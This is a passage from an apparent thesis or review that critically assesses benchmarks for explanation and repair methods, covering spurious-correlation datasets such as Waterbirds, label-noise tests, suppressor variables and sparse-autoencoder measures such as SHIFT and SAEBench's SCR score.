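The first term keeps the label changes small, and the second keeps the model accurate on the changed labels. The third makes the model's predictions agree with the expert's labels $\tilde y_j$ on the $m$ audit examples, weighted by the expert's confidence $c_j$. The last, $D(\theta)$, penalises disagreement with the expert about which concepts matter. The problem is bilevel because $\theta$ is constrained to be the result of training on the changed labels.

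A large label change suggests that the original label was wrong, and also supplies a correction. If the importance of the concepts for an image changes a lot, the old model probably relied on a spurious signal there. Adebayo reports these results:

| Test | Method | Dog breeds | Waterbirds | Hand radiographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong labels (AUC) | Model guiding | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
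| | Influence functions | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| | DUTI | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Finding images on which the model relies on the signal (AUC) | Model guiding | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| | Errors of a simple model | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Worst-group accuracy (percent) | Model guiding | 85.5 | 93.1 | 73.0 |
| | Group DRO | 63.7 | 89.2 | 41.3 |
| | Ordinary training | 61.1 | 72.6 | 21.6 |

Model guiding builds on DUTI, a 2018 algorithm that was slightly better at finding wrong labels on all three datasets. DUTI was also clearly better at suggesting the right correction on the radiographs (0.85 against 0.73), although Adebayo describes the two as similar. But DUTI has no way to find images affected by a spurious signal, so the best method on the label test cannot be run on the spurious-signal test.

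Model guiding's scores do not rise and fall together across datasets either. It found the spurious signal best on the radiographs, where its worst-group accuracy was lowest. Three datasets can only illustrate this, and the radiographs may simply be a harder task.

The large advantage over group DRO should be treated with some caution. Adebayo says model guiding works without knowledge of the spurious signal, but an expert specifies which concepts should matter, and group DRO does not receive that information. The audit set should also come from a different source than the training data, and the misleading correlation may not hold there. Worst-group accuracy measures how well the model was repaired, not the quality of the explanation. By the time of the thesis, Adebayo had presented the method only at workshops, so these results need independent confirmation.

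### The toolbox proposal

*Explainable machine Learning is reading tea leaves* uses the example of Guided Backpropagation to argue that researchers should say when, and for what task, a method works. The deck calls this the "toolbox approach". A report of a test should specify the data type, the model's architecture, the loss, whether training was standard or adversarial, and whether the user is a researcher or a layperson.

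Such details can change the result. Second derivatives helped find wrong labels in translation but did little on handwritten digits, and the source tag on horse pictures misled one classifier but hardly affected another. Adebayo also cites Shah and co-authors (2021), who found that gradients highlight the features that distinguish the classes in adversarially trained networks but not in ordinary ones. A heat map that fails on an ordinary network might therefore work on an adversarially trained one.

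The proposal would require many experiments, however. The slides' examples include four types of data and two options each for architecture, loss, training and user, which makes 64 settings. Testing all three faults in each setting would take 192 experiments for a single method. If researchers test only a few settings, a method's supporters can say that any failure came from testing it in the wrong one.

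Researchers who know why a method succeeds or fails may need fewer tests. A gradient map contains no term for the training label, which is a reason to expect it to be poor at finding wrong labels in text or sound as well as in photographs. There is no comparable reason to expect Guided Backpropagation's score of 0.81 for a tag on hand radiographs to carry over to a different signal or network, so researchers would have to test it again.

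## Do the standard datasets measure what they are said to measure?

Most scores for repair methods such as group DRO and DFR come from a few datasets, especially Waterbirds. If a dataset poorly represents the fault it is meant to test, a method can do well on it and still fail where the fault arises naturally. Tests of explanation methods can also mislead because the answer the tester treats as correct may be wrong.

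### The same methods in a different order

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared how repair methods rank on different datasets. It used the worst-group accuracies that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published in *Change is Hard* for SubpopBench, a large suite of datasets. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 classes in six kinds of setting, were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

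This reversal is less certain than it looks. In Yang and colleagues' main results, where no method received group labels, DFR came first on both datasets, with 89.0 percent on Waterbirds and 38.0 percent on NICO++. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, DFR did not come first on either dataset.

Chance may also affect how methods rank on NICO++. Its 17,483 test images fall into as many as 360 combinations of class and setting, which leaves fewer than 50 images for each on average. With 50 images, an accuracy of 35 percent has a standard error of nearly 7 points, more than the 5.8-point standard deviation of the methods' scores. The methods are all tested on the same images, so some of this error cancels out, but small differences between them still mean little. However, Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in another suite, WILDS.

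### Criteria for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three conditions for a benchmark. The first, "ERM Failure", is that empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual method of training a model to minimise average loss, does much worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is no gap for other methods to reduce. The second, "Discriminative Power", is that different methods get different worst-group accuracies. The third, "Convergent Validity", is that the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

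The last condition needs a measure of similarity. The correlation between signal and label is not enough, because a network that sees only in greyscale cannot use a colour, however well the colour predicts the label. Bell and colleagues therefore train the same network twice, once in the ordinary way ($M_{\mathrm{ERM}}$) and once with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group ($M_{\mathrm{RW}}$). They then compare the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels in the worst group:

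$$K = \log \frac{P(Y^{\mathrm{worst}} \mid X^{\mathrm{worst}}, M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y^{\mathrm{worst}} \mid X^{\mathrm{worst}}, M_{\mathrm{ERM}})} .$$

If the reweighted network gives a single image's correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ordinary network gives it 0.4, the result for that image is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A high $K$ means that the spurious signal accounts for much of the task's difficulty. Bell and colleagues then measured how quickly each benchmark's agreement with the others fell as the difference in $K$ grew. A steep fall counts as high convergent validity.

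| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG (altered backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. ImageNetBG fails every condition, and MultiNLI fails the last one, though its creators did not design it as a test of spurious signals. NICO++ has the lowest $K$, at −0.47. Its worst groups are apparently hard for other reasons, so there was little reason to expect the same ranking as on Waterbirds.

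Waterbirds does well here partly because the comparison includes Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds that Bell and colleagues made as a check. Agreement between two near-copies adds to the convergent validity of both, but it is poor evidence that either resembles a real problem. Convergent validity can never fully settle whether a benchmark is realistic, because benchmarks can agree while sharing the same unrealistic feature. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) nevertheless extends the approach to 56 AI benchmarks, and also checks whether tests of different things give different results.

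Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute $K$ for their own data and choose the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest value, but similarity in $K$ seems to be a weak guide. Although this rule gave or tied for the best result on five of eight datasets in their trial, it never beat the better of two simpler rules by more than 1.1 points, and on a dataset of cats and dogs it did 7.7 points worse than averaging over the valid benchmarks.

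### What Waterbirds and CelebA leave out

Yang and colleagues distinguish four reasons a model may perform badly on a subgroup. The subgroup's attribute may be spuriously correlated with the label, it may be rare, it may be missing from the training data, or the class may be rare. They tested 20 methods on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. Without group labels, the methods improved on ordinary training when the cause was a spurious correlation or a rare class. They helped little when the attribute was rare, and did worse than ordinary training when it was missing.

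Retraining only the last layer on balanced data shows the same pattern, adding 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for rare classes but nothing for rare attributes. Success on Waterbirds is therefore poor evidence that a method will help patients who are simply underrepresented in the data.

CelebA also mixes two of these causes, because only 15 percent of the people in it are blond. Yang and colleagues tested a method that samples each class equally often, without using group labels. It raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6 to 74.1 percent with no information about gender, but added less than a point on Waterbirds. Much of the failure on CelebA thus seems to come from the overall shortage of blond people.

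Worst-group accuracy can rise while precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, falls. Suppose a model classifies 10 ill and 90 healthy patients, and flags 6 of the ill and 4 of the healthy as ill. Its worst group is the ill patients, at 60 percent accuracy. After retraining, it flags 9 of the ill and 21 of the healthy. The worst group is now the healthy patients, at 77 percent, but the precision for the ill class has fallen from 60 to 30 percent. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and the precision of the class where it is lowest, in representative datasets.

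They also found a partial remedy for the lack of group labels when tuning. On six datasets, stopping training when accuracy on the worst *class* peaked gave worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points lower than with the best possible choice. With overall accuracy as the criterion, it was 15.0 points lower.

Two later collections make the spurious signal harder to deal with. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced the SpuCo datasets. In one of these, SpuCoSun, the network must recognise types of place, and the spurious signal is an object that an image generator added. In the easy version, recreational places usually contain a golf ball. In the harder version, the object may be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and a network learns this more varied signal more slowly.

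How quickly a network learns the signal matters for methods such as JTT that infer the groups from the network's errors. If the network learns the signal early, the images it misclassifies at that stage are mostly ones that lack the signal. A network that learns the signal slowly is also using the real features by the time it has learned it, so its errors separate the groups less well. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 63.5 percent with the fast signal and 55.8 percent with the slow one, while balancing the true groups gave 64.4 and 69.9 percent, respectively. But EIIL, which also infers groups, did about equally well on both versions, so the problem doesn't affect every such method in the same way.

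Joshi and colleagues also found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew with the number of groups, from at most 5 points with four groups to 18 points with sixteen. Waterbirds and CelebA each have only four groups. The researchers concede that the comparison isn't controlled, because changing the number of groups changes other things about the data.

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) contains 152,064 generated pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the hardest version, the training pictures show bulldogs and dachshunds on beaches or in snow, and labradors and corgis on mountains or in deserts. The test pictures swap the two pairs of backgrounds. No background identifies a single breed. The training data contain no exceptions to these pairings, so there is no small group that a method could weight more heavily. The best of six methods reached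 68.9 percent accuracy on the test pictures and ordinary training reached 58.7 percent, although all of them scored 98 to 99 percent on pictures like those in the training data.

A harder benchmark is not necessarily more realistic, because correlations outside experiments seldom hold without exception in one place and reverse completely in another. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested robust methods on clinical data with planted correlations. The methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme, and even then they did far worse than a model trained on data without the planted correlation. A benchmark built from extreme correlations can therefore make these methods look more useful than they would be in a hospital.

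### Test settings in which the spurious signal still works

Researchers usually call a correlation spurious if it fails to hold at test time, according to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a study of how the field uses the term. Whether a dataset contains a spurious correlation then depends on the choice of test data.

Suppose one model diagnoses patients using only a hospital tag in the image, and another uses only the anatomy and is 80 percent accurate at every hospital. The tag agrees with the diagnosis in 90 percent of images at the first hospital, 85 percent at a second and 50 percent at a third, so the tag model is more accurate at the first two and less accurate at the third. A benchmark that used the second hospital to test performance in a new setting would lead developers to choose the tag model, even though it ignores the anatomy.

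In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks do not test whether spurious correlations harm a model in a new setting. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are generally also more accurate in the new setting, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Some researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues attribute the pattern to test data in which the correlations never shift in a harmful way. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives theoretical evidence that a reliable benchmark must reverse the spurious correlation or weaken it enough.

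*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article on this research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the team found accuracy on the line in many of the image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used suites. The researchers recommend choosing benchmarks without it and warn against averaging results across datasets.

Averaging results within a dataset can also hide failures caused by spurious correlations. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, which searches the data from a new setting for subsets on which higher accuracy in the original setting predicts lower accuracy in the new one, the reverse of the usual pattern. These subsets sometimes made up more than half of the standard test data. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical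 to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example from chest X-rays, where models with better overall diagnoses did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

OODSelect picks examples because they show the reversal, so it could produce some reversal even from noise. The researchers report that the subsets are coherent in content, and they took steps to separate these subsets from examples that are simply difficult. A further check would be whether the same subsets still show the reversal in newly trained models. If they do, a worst-group score for a few predefined groups misses a large part of the failure, and explaining what these patients have in common would be a useful task for slice discovery.

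### Random flips and human mistakes

The label-flipping test has a similar weakness. Most researchers flip labels at random, but people mislabel images that are hard to tell apart. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, asked three paid annotators to label each training image in CIFAR-10. Individual annotators' labels were wrong about 17 or 18 percent of the time, and majority votes about 9 percent. The errors depended on the image as well as its class, whereas most artificial noise and confident learning are based on the assumption that all images in a class are equally likely to be mislabeled.

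A small example shows how this can change the ranking of two methods. Assume that a network has not seen these three images in training:

| Image | Probability of given label | Highest other probability | Loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer randomly relabelled "truck" | 0.001 | 0.95 | 6.91 | −0.95 |
| Wolf that an annotator took for a husky | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.20 | −0.35 |
| Unusual picture with the correct label | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.61 | 0.10 |

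Loss and margin both rank the deer as most suspicious, so a test with randomly flipped labels would show no difference between them. A test with human labelling mistakes would show that margin is better here, because it ranks the wolf as more suspicious than the correctly labelled picture, while loss does the opposite.

Consistent mistakes are worse still. If annotators label 70 percent of malamutes as huskies, a network trained on those labels will predict "husky" for malamutes, and the ranking will flag the 30 percent that are labeled correctly. Flipping a tenth of the labels at random doesn't create this problem, because most malamutes would keep their correct label.

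Experiments give clearer evidence about how hard label errors are to detect than about how detection methods rank. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) introduced errors from human annotators into text datasets and found them harder to detect than artificial ones. Ranking held-out examples by their loss worked better than more complex detection methods, which strengthens the case for simple baselines. For influence methods, the nearest comparison comes from Schioppa and colleagues. They found that Arnoldi beat RandProj by a wide margin on shuffled translations, but only narrowly when they used the rankings to filter naturally noisy web data. The order stayed the same, but the two tests used such different scores that the change in the gap is hard to interpret.

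Correcting the wrong labels in a benchmark doesn't necessarily make it a better measure. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared original and reworked tests of common sense for language models. The reworked versions mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals and were no better at predicting performance on other tasks.

### A fault in the data and reliance in the model

A tester who pastes a tag onto one class of radiographs knows that the data contain a misleading signal, but not whether the model uses it. For example, the deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues trained hardly used the source tags on the horse pictures. A heat map that did not highlight the tag would have been right for that network, but a test that took the tag as the correct answer would have scored the map as wrong.

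The spurious score avoids this error by checking that adding the tag changes the output. But a high score doesn't show which pixels the network uses. The network might recognise the letters "MGH" by one stroke of the M. A heat map that highlights only this stroke would then be more accurate than one that covers the whole tag, but it would match the tester's ideal map less well.

The network may also need pixels outside the tag. Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable if it is unrelated to the label but helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Let $y$ be $+1$ for ill patients and $-1$ for healthy ones. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of a spot on the lung, which depends on the illness and on the exposure $e$ of the image, and let $x_2$ be the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on the exposure:

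$$x_1 = y + e, \qquad x_2 = e, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = y .$$

The corner alone carries no information about the illness, but subtracting it from the lung spot removes the exposure $e$, so the model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ is always right. If $e$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model that uses only the lung spot is right 84 percent of the time. The gradient of $f$ is $(1,-1)$, so a gradient map marks the corner as strongly as the lung.

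Stefan Haufe and colleagues regard this as a false positive. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They created linear data in which every such association is known, and most of the explanation methods they tested could not distinguish suppressors from informative features. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion by calculation for a two-feature problem like the one above.

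Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024) extended the test to images in *XAI-TRIS*. They trained networks to classify small Tetris-like shapes against various backgrounds, in one linear and three non-linear tasks. In some images, neighbouring pixels shared noise, so background pixels could act as suppressors. Popular explanation methods often did no better than random scores or edge detectors. Explanations also differed greatly between network architectures trained on the same task.

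These results are a serious warning against reading a heat map as a picture of the disease. They are weaker evidence about debugging, because the model in the example does use the corner. Raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers its output by 1. If a second hospital's scanner gave the corner a random brightness with the same spread but unrelated to the exposure, the model's accuracy would fall to 76 percent, below the 84 percent of a model that ignores the corner. A developer would want to know about this weakness, but a method that hid the corner because it is unrelated to the label would conceal it. Adebayo's definition of a spurious signal also excludes the corner, because the corner's correlation with the label is zero in both hospitals.

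The corner should score zero if a benchmark tests which features carry information about the label, but as high as the lung if it tests which features the model relies on. A benchmark has to specify which of the two it tests, and a method that fails one version may give the correct result for the other.

### Why plant faults at all

Despite these problems, planted faults let a tester measure how often a method misses a fault, because the tester knows that the fault is there. Nobody can count the natural faults that the heat maps of Lapuschkin and colleagues missed. Planting a fault also lets the tester vary its strength and train a second model that differs only in lacking it. A method's failure on a conspicuous planted tag is informative even if real signals look different, because real signals are unlikely to be easier to find.

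People can also verify natural faults afterwards, as paid workers did for ImageNet's labels, but the cases they don't check remain unverified. A reasonable compromise would be to plant faults that imitate natural ones, for example by using real annotators' mistakes, and to confirm the results on a smaller set of verified natural faults.

The makers of such a dataset should show that ordinary training on it produces the intended fault before anyone gives its scores much weight. For a spurious signal, they should change the signal in the input and measure the effect on the output, and also test the model where the correlation weakens or reverses. The smallest group must have enough test images to distinguish the methods. At an accuracy of 80 percent, for example, a standard error of 2 points requires 400 images. The makers should also include models without the fault, simple baselines and several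 training runs, so that testers can recognise false alarms and chance differences.

The tagged hand radiographs of Adebayo and colleagues meet more of these conditions than most datasets for testing explanations. The ideal heat map is still uncertain, because the researchers showed that the faulty networks used the tag, but not which of its pixels mattered or whether the networks also needed the pixels around it. One way to find out would be to cover parts of the tag and its surroundings in turn and record how the output changes.

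## Do the three problems still fit large language models?

A classifier of radiographs or birds has one right answer for each input. A large language model instead receives a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a training text consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, its loss is

$$\ell = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

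When a language model is trained to predict the next token, each token is first a label and then part of the input for the tokens that follow. No annotator assigned these labels, and it is often unclear what would make one wrong. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is an error in an encyclopaedia but not in a list of common mistakes. Once the model is in use, a question may have many good answers, so there is no single $y$ to compare the output with.

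Many language model developers also don't disclose the vast collections of text they use for training. Without this data, outsiders can't rank the training examples or search them for the equivalent of a hospital tag.

The explanations have changed as well. According to Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, much early research explained a model's sensitivity to its inputs and training data. Larger networks led researchers to ask why a model had made a particular decision, and to develop methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a model solves a whole class of problems by examining its internal components. For Sharkey and colleagues, people understand these mechanisms if they can use their knowledge to predict the network's behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. This is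 close to the idea that understanding a system means being able to repair it, but it also counts prediction as evidence of understanding.

The slides in *Explainable machine Learning is reading tea leaves* call such changes the moving substrate, and earlier findings about explanations may no longer hold after them. One of their examples is the switch from LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time, to transformers, the architecture of today's language models. Another is the switch from supervised training to contrastive losses, which train a network to represent matching inputs similarly.

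### Sparse autoencoders

The obvious components to explain are single neurons, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes the list of numbers $x$ that a layer produces for a token, called the activations, and rewrites it as a much longer list $h$ in which most entries are zero:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D .$$

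Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$, so the autoencoder must reconstruct the activations from as few active entries as possible. Each entry of $h$ measures the strength of one "feature". People interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. Unlike with TCAV, nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand.

### Professors and nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features to find and remove a spurious signal. Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data contained equal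 numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

Their method, SHIFT, starts by estimating how much each feature affects the classifier's performance $m$. If a feature has the value $a$, setting it to zero changes $m$ by about $-a\,\partial m/\partial a$. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that adds up gradients at ten points between $a$ and zero, much as Integrated Gradients does for pixels. This left 67 features, and the researchers inspected each by reading the texts that activated it and checking which words it made more likely. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promoted language associated with women, and set them to zero. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the same biased data.

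These are the accuracies on the balanced test data, in percent:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
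| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column gives the share of predictions that match the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50. The first two columns also reveal how the classifier did when gender was misleading. Let $a$ be its accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $b$ its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. The profession score is $P = (a+b)/2$. In the second half of the data a correct profession is a wrong gender, so the gender score is $G = (a+1-b)/2$. Subtracting gives

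$$b = P - G + \tfrac12 .$$

The original classifier was correct on 99.3 percent of examples where gender and profession were paired as in the training data, but on only 24.5 percent of examples where they were not, so it mostly predicted gender. After SHIFT, these accuracies were 92.5 and 84.5 percent.

This is a strong result for an explanation method. The repair used no examples in which gender and profession disagreed, whereas group DRO and DFR both need them. The researchers' judgement also matched or beat a selection made with gender labels. When they tried the same procedure with neurons, almost none were interpretable, and they gave up on the comparison.

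Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT does not require anyone to know the signal in advance, but they had built the dataset and knew that gender was the spurious signal. This made their test easier than a search for an unknown signal. Someone without that knowledge might still have rejected the same features, because language associated with women is plainly no reason to call somebody a nurse. A feature that responds to the names of certain universities, for example, would be harder to judge. It would be useful to repeat the test by giving the 67 features to people who had not been told about gender. Gendered words are also easy to delete from a biography, so when the tester already suspects gender, a classifier trained without those words would have been a natural baseline.

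SHIFT avoids the difficulty that heat maps had with untagged radiographs, because the tester doesn't need to pick the right example. Every training biography contains the signal, and SHIFT selects features by their effect over the whole training set.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with a specialised autoencoder in place of the general one and reported a gain of 1.7 percent in profession accuracy. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated it on three language models with a new method, CircuitLasso, which matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's profession accuracy with fewer features and much less computing time. The finding has therefore held across at least some changes of model, though every version uses the same dataset and known signal.

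### A score for autoencoders

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) turned the experiment into an automatic measure called spurious correlation removal (SCR), one of eight measures they used to compare more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs. For SCR, they used four pairs of professions, including surgeon and psychologist, with gender as the spurious signal, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as books and CDs, with positive or negative sentiment as the signal.

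For each pair, a program trains a classifier on perfectly biased data. It then trains a second classifier to predict the spurious signal, uses it to rank the autoencoder's features, and sets the top $n$ to zero. The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves on balanced data:

$$S = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}} .$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the accuracy before the removal, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended label. For SHIFT without retraining, the score would be $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9) = 0.86$.

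Automating the test changes what it measures. In the original experiment, a person had to recognise that some features were irrelevant to the job. In SCR, the program receives labels for the spurious signal and uses them to choose the features. A high score therefore shows that the autoencoder keeps gender separate from profession, but not that a person reading its features would notice the spurious signal.

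Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences between designs on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of generality at once, scored best, and they report that such hierarchical designs lead by 30 to 40 percent on measures like SCR. The advantage did not appear on the smaller model Pythia-160M. The researchers suggest that small models represent professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. The results of such comparisons can therefore depend on the underlying model, and a developer who had compared the designs only on Pythia would have missed the difference.

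A more basic doubt is whether the measures in SAEBench are reliable. Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, later examined them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He first scored one public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. With 10 features removed, the average SCR score was 0.174, and two autoencoders scored once each would have to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 features removed, the average was 0.351 and the required difference was 0.086.

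These scores are far below the 0.86 calculated for SHIFT, but the results are only loosely comparable. Marks and colleagues chose features by hand from autoencoders throughout a different model, whereas Chanin's scores are for one autoencoder at one layer.

Repeating the test can average out the noise, so Chanin's other findings matter more. He saved copies of four autoencoders as they trained. The SCR scores of two of them fell during training when 10 features were removed, as if the autoencoders were getting worse. SCR also declined when 500 were removed.

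He then used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, where one can calculate how well an autoencoder has recovered the truth. He trained 35 autoencoders on them and added a perfect one, whose features were exactly the true ones. With 10 features removed, SCR ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35. The rank correlation between SCR and the match with the true features was:

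| Features removed | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true quality | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The fixed number of removals may explain much of this. If a perfect autoencoder has a single feature for the spurious signal, removing 10 features also deletes nine others, some of which may carry the intended signal. Removing 500 does far more damage. An autoencoder that spreads the spurious signal over many features loses less. If this is right, a fairer version of SCR would remove only as many features as each autoencoder uses for the spurious signal.

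Karvonen and colleagues had mostly reported results with 20 features removed and had found that the ranking of designs broke down at 500, so the strongly negative correlation comes from a setting they did not recommend. But the correlation was already −0.31 with 50 removed, within the range they considered stable. When Chanin varied the artificial model, the correlation at the standard setting ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. He advises researchers not to use SCR at all. His validity test relies on artificial data, which may differ from real activations in ways that matter. Even so, SCR ranked the right answer below a dozen wrong ones, and nobody seems to have offered the defence it needs.

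Other researchers had already drawn conclusions from SCR. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a short round of fine-tuning raised several scores for autoencoders but lowered SCR, and suggests a trade-off between different goals of interpretability. Given Chanin's audit, the drop could just as well be due to a flaw in SCR. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) uses SCR as one of five measures to evaluate a new training method.

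Three months after the audit, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) still describes SCR as a test of whether an autoencoder can remove shortcuts such as gender bias. Its worked example takes the baseline accuracy from biased data (95 percent) and the best accuracy from balanced data (75 percent). These numbers make the denominator of the SAEBench formula negative, so a lower accuracy after the removal would give a higher score. The example is only an illustration and may not affect the paper's measurements, but it shows how easily researchers can reuse a standard measure without checking what it rewards.

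### Probes and wrong labels

Ordinary classifiers are also built on language models, and their training data can still contain wrong labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders help in such cases. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page, and trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. An ordinary probe receives the activations themselves, while an autoencoder probe receives only the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average values differ most between the two classes. The researchers expected that features that matched real concepts would help when the training data were poor.

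They degraded the data in four ways. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples between 5 and 95 percent, flipped up to half of the labels, and changed the test data, for instance by translating them into another language. For the first two conditions, they tried several methods and kept the one that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might. Adding autoencoder probes to those methods brought no meaningful improvement on average. Flipped labels also corrupt the validation data, so for that condition they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe did no better, and it often did worse when the test data were changed.

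One feature illustrates the last failure. It was active on mentions of living rooms and almost perfectly separated English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from those that didn't, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature did not respond to the French words. Someone reading its description would have thought it represented the concept of a living room.

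Unlike the older label-flipping test, the label-noise experiment doesn't measure whether a method identifies which labels are wrong. A probe could be robust to wrong labels without identifying them.

A second finding is closer to the older test. The CoLA dataset contains sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a feature that was active on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled grammatical. They asked three large language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences and took the majority vote as the correct answer. The vote differed from the label for 25 percent of the sentences. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with 13 percent of the labels, so the real error rate is uncertain.

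On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. This looks like a success for the autoencoder, but over all the sentences the feature, the logistic regression and the original labels had about the same accuracy. Suppose that a share $\rho$ of the labels is wrong, and that a classifier contradicts wrong labels in a share $T$ of all sentences and correct labels in a share $F$. With only two classes, contradicting a wrong label means being right, so the classifier's accuracy is

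$$1 - \rho + T - F .$$

If a classifier has the same accuracy as the original labels, $1-\rho$, then $T$ must equal $F$, and half of the labels it contradicts are wrong. This holds for both the feature and logistic regression, so a person who checked the flagged labels would have found errors at about the same rate with either. The feature found more errors, but it therefore also raised more false alarms. Kantamneni and colleagues report that logistic regression also pointed to mislabelled sentences.

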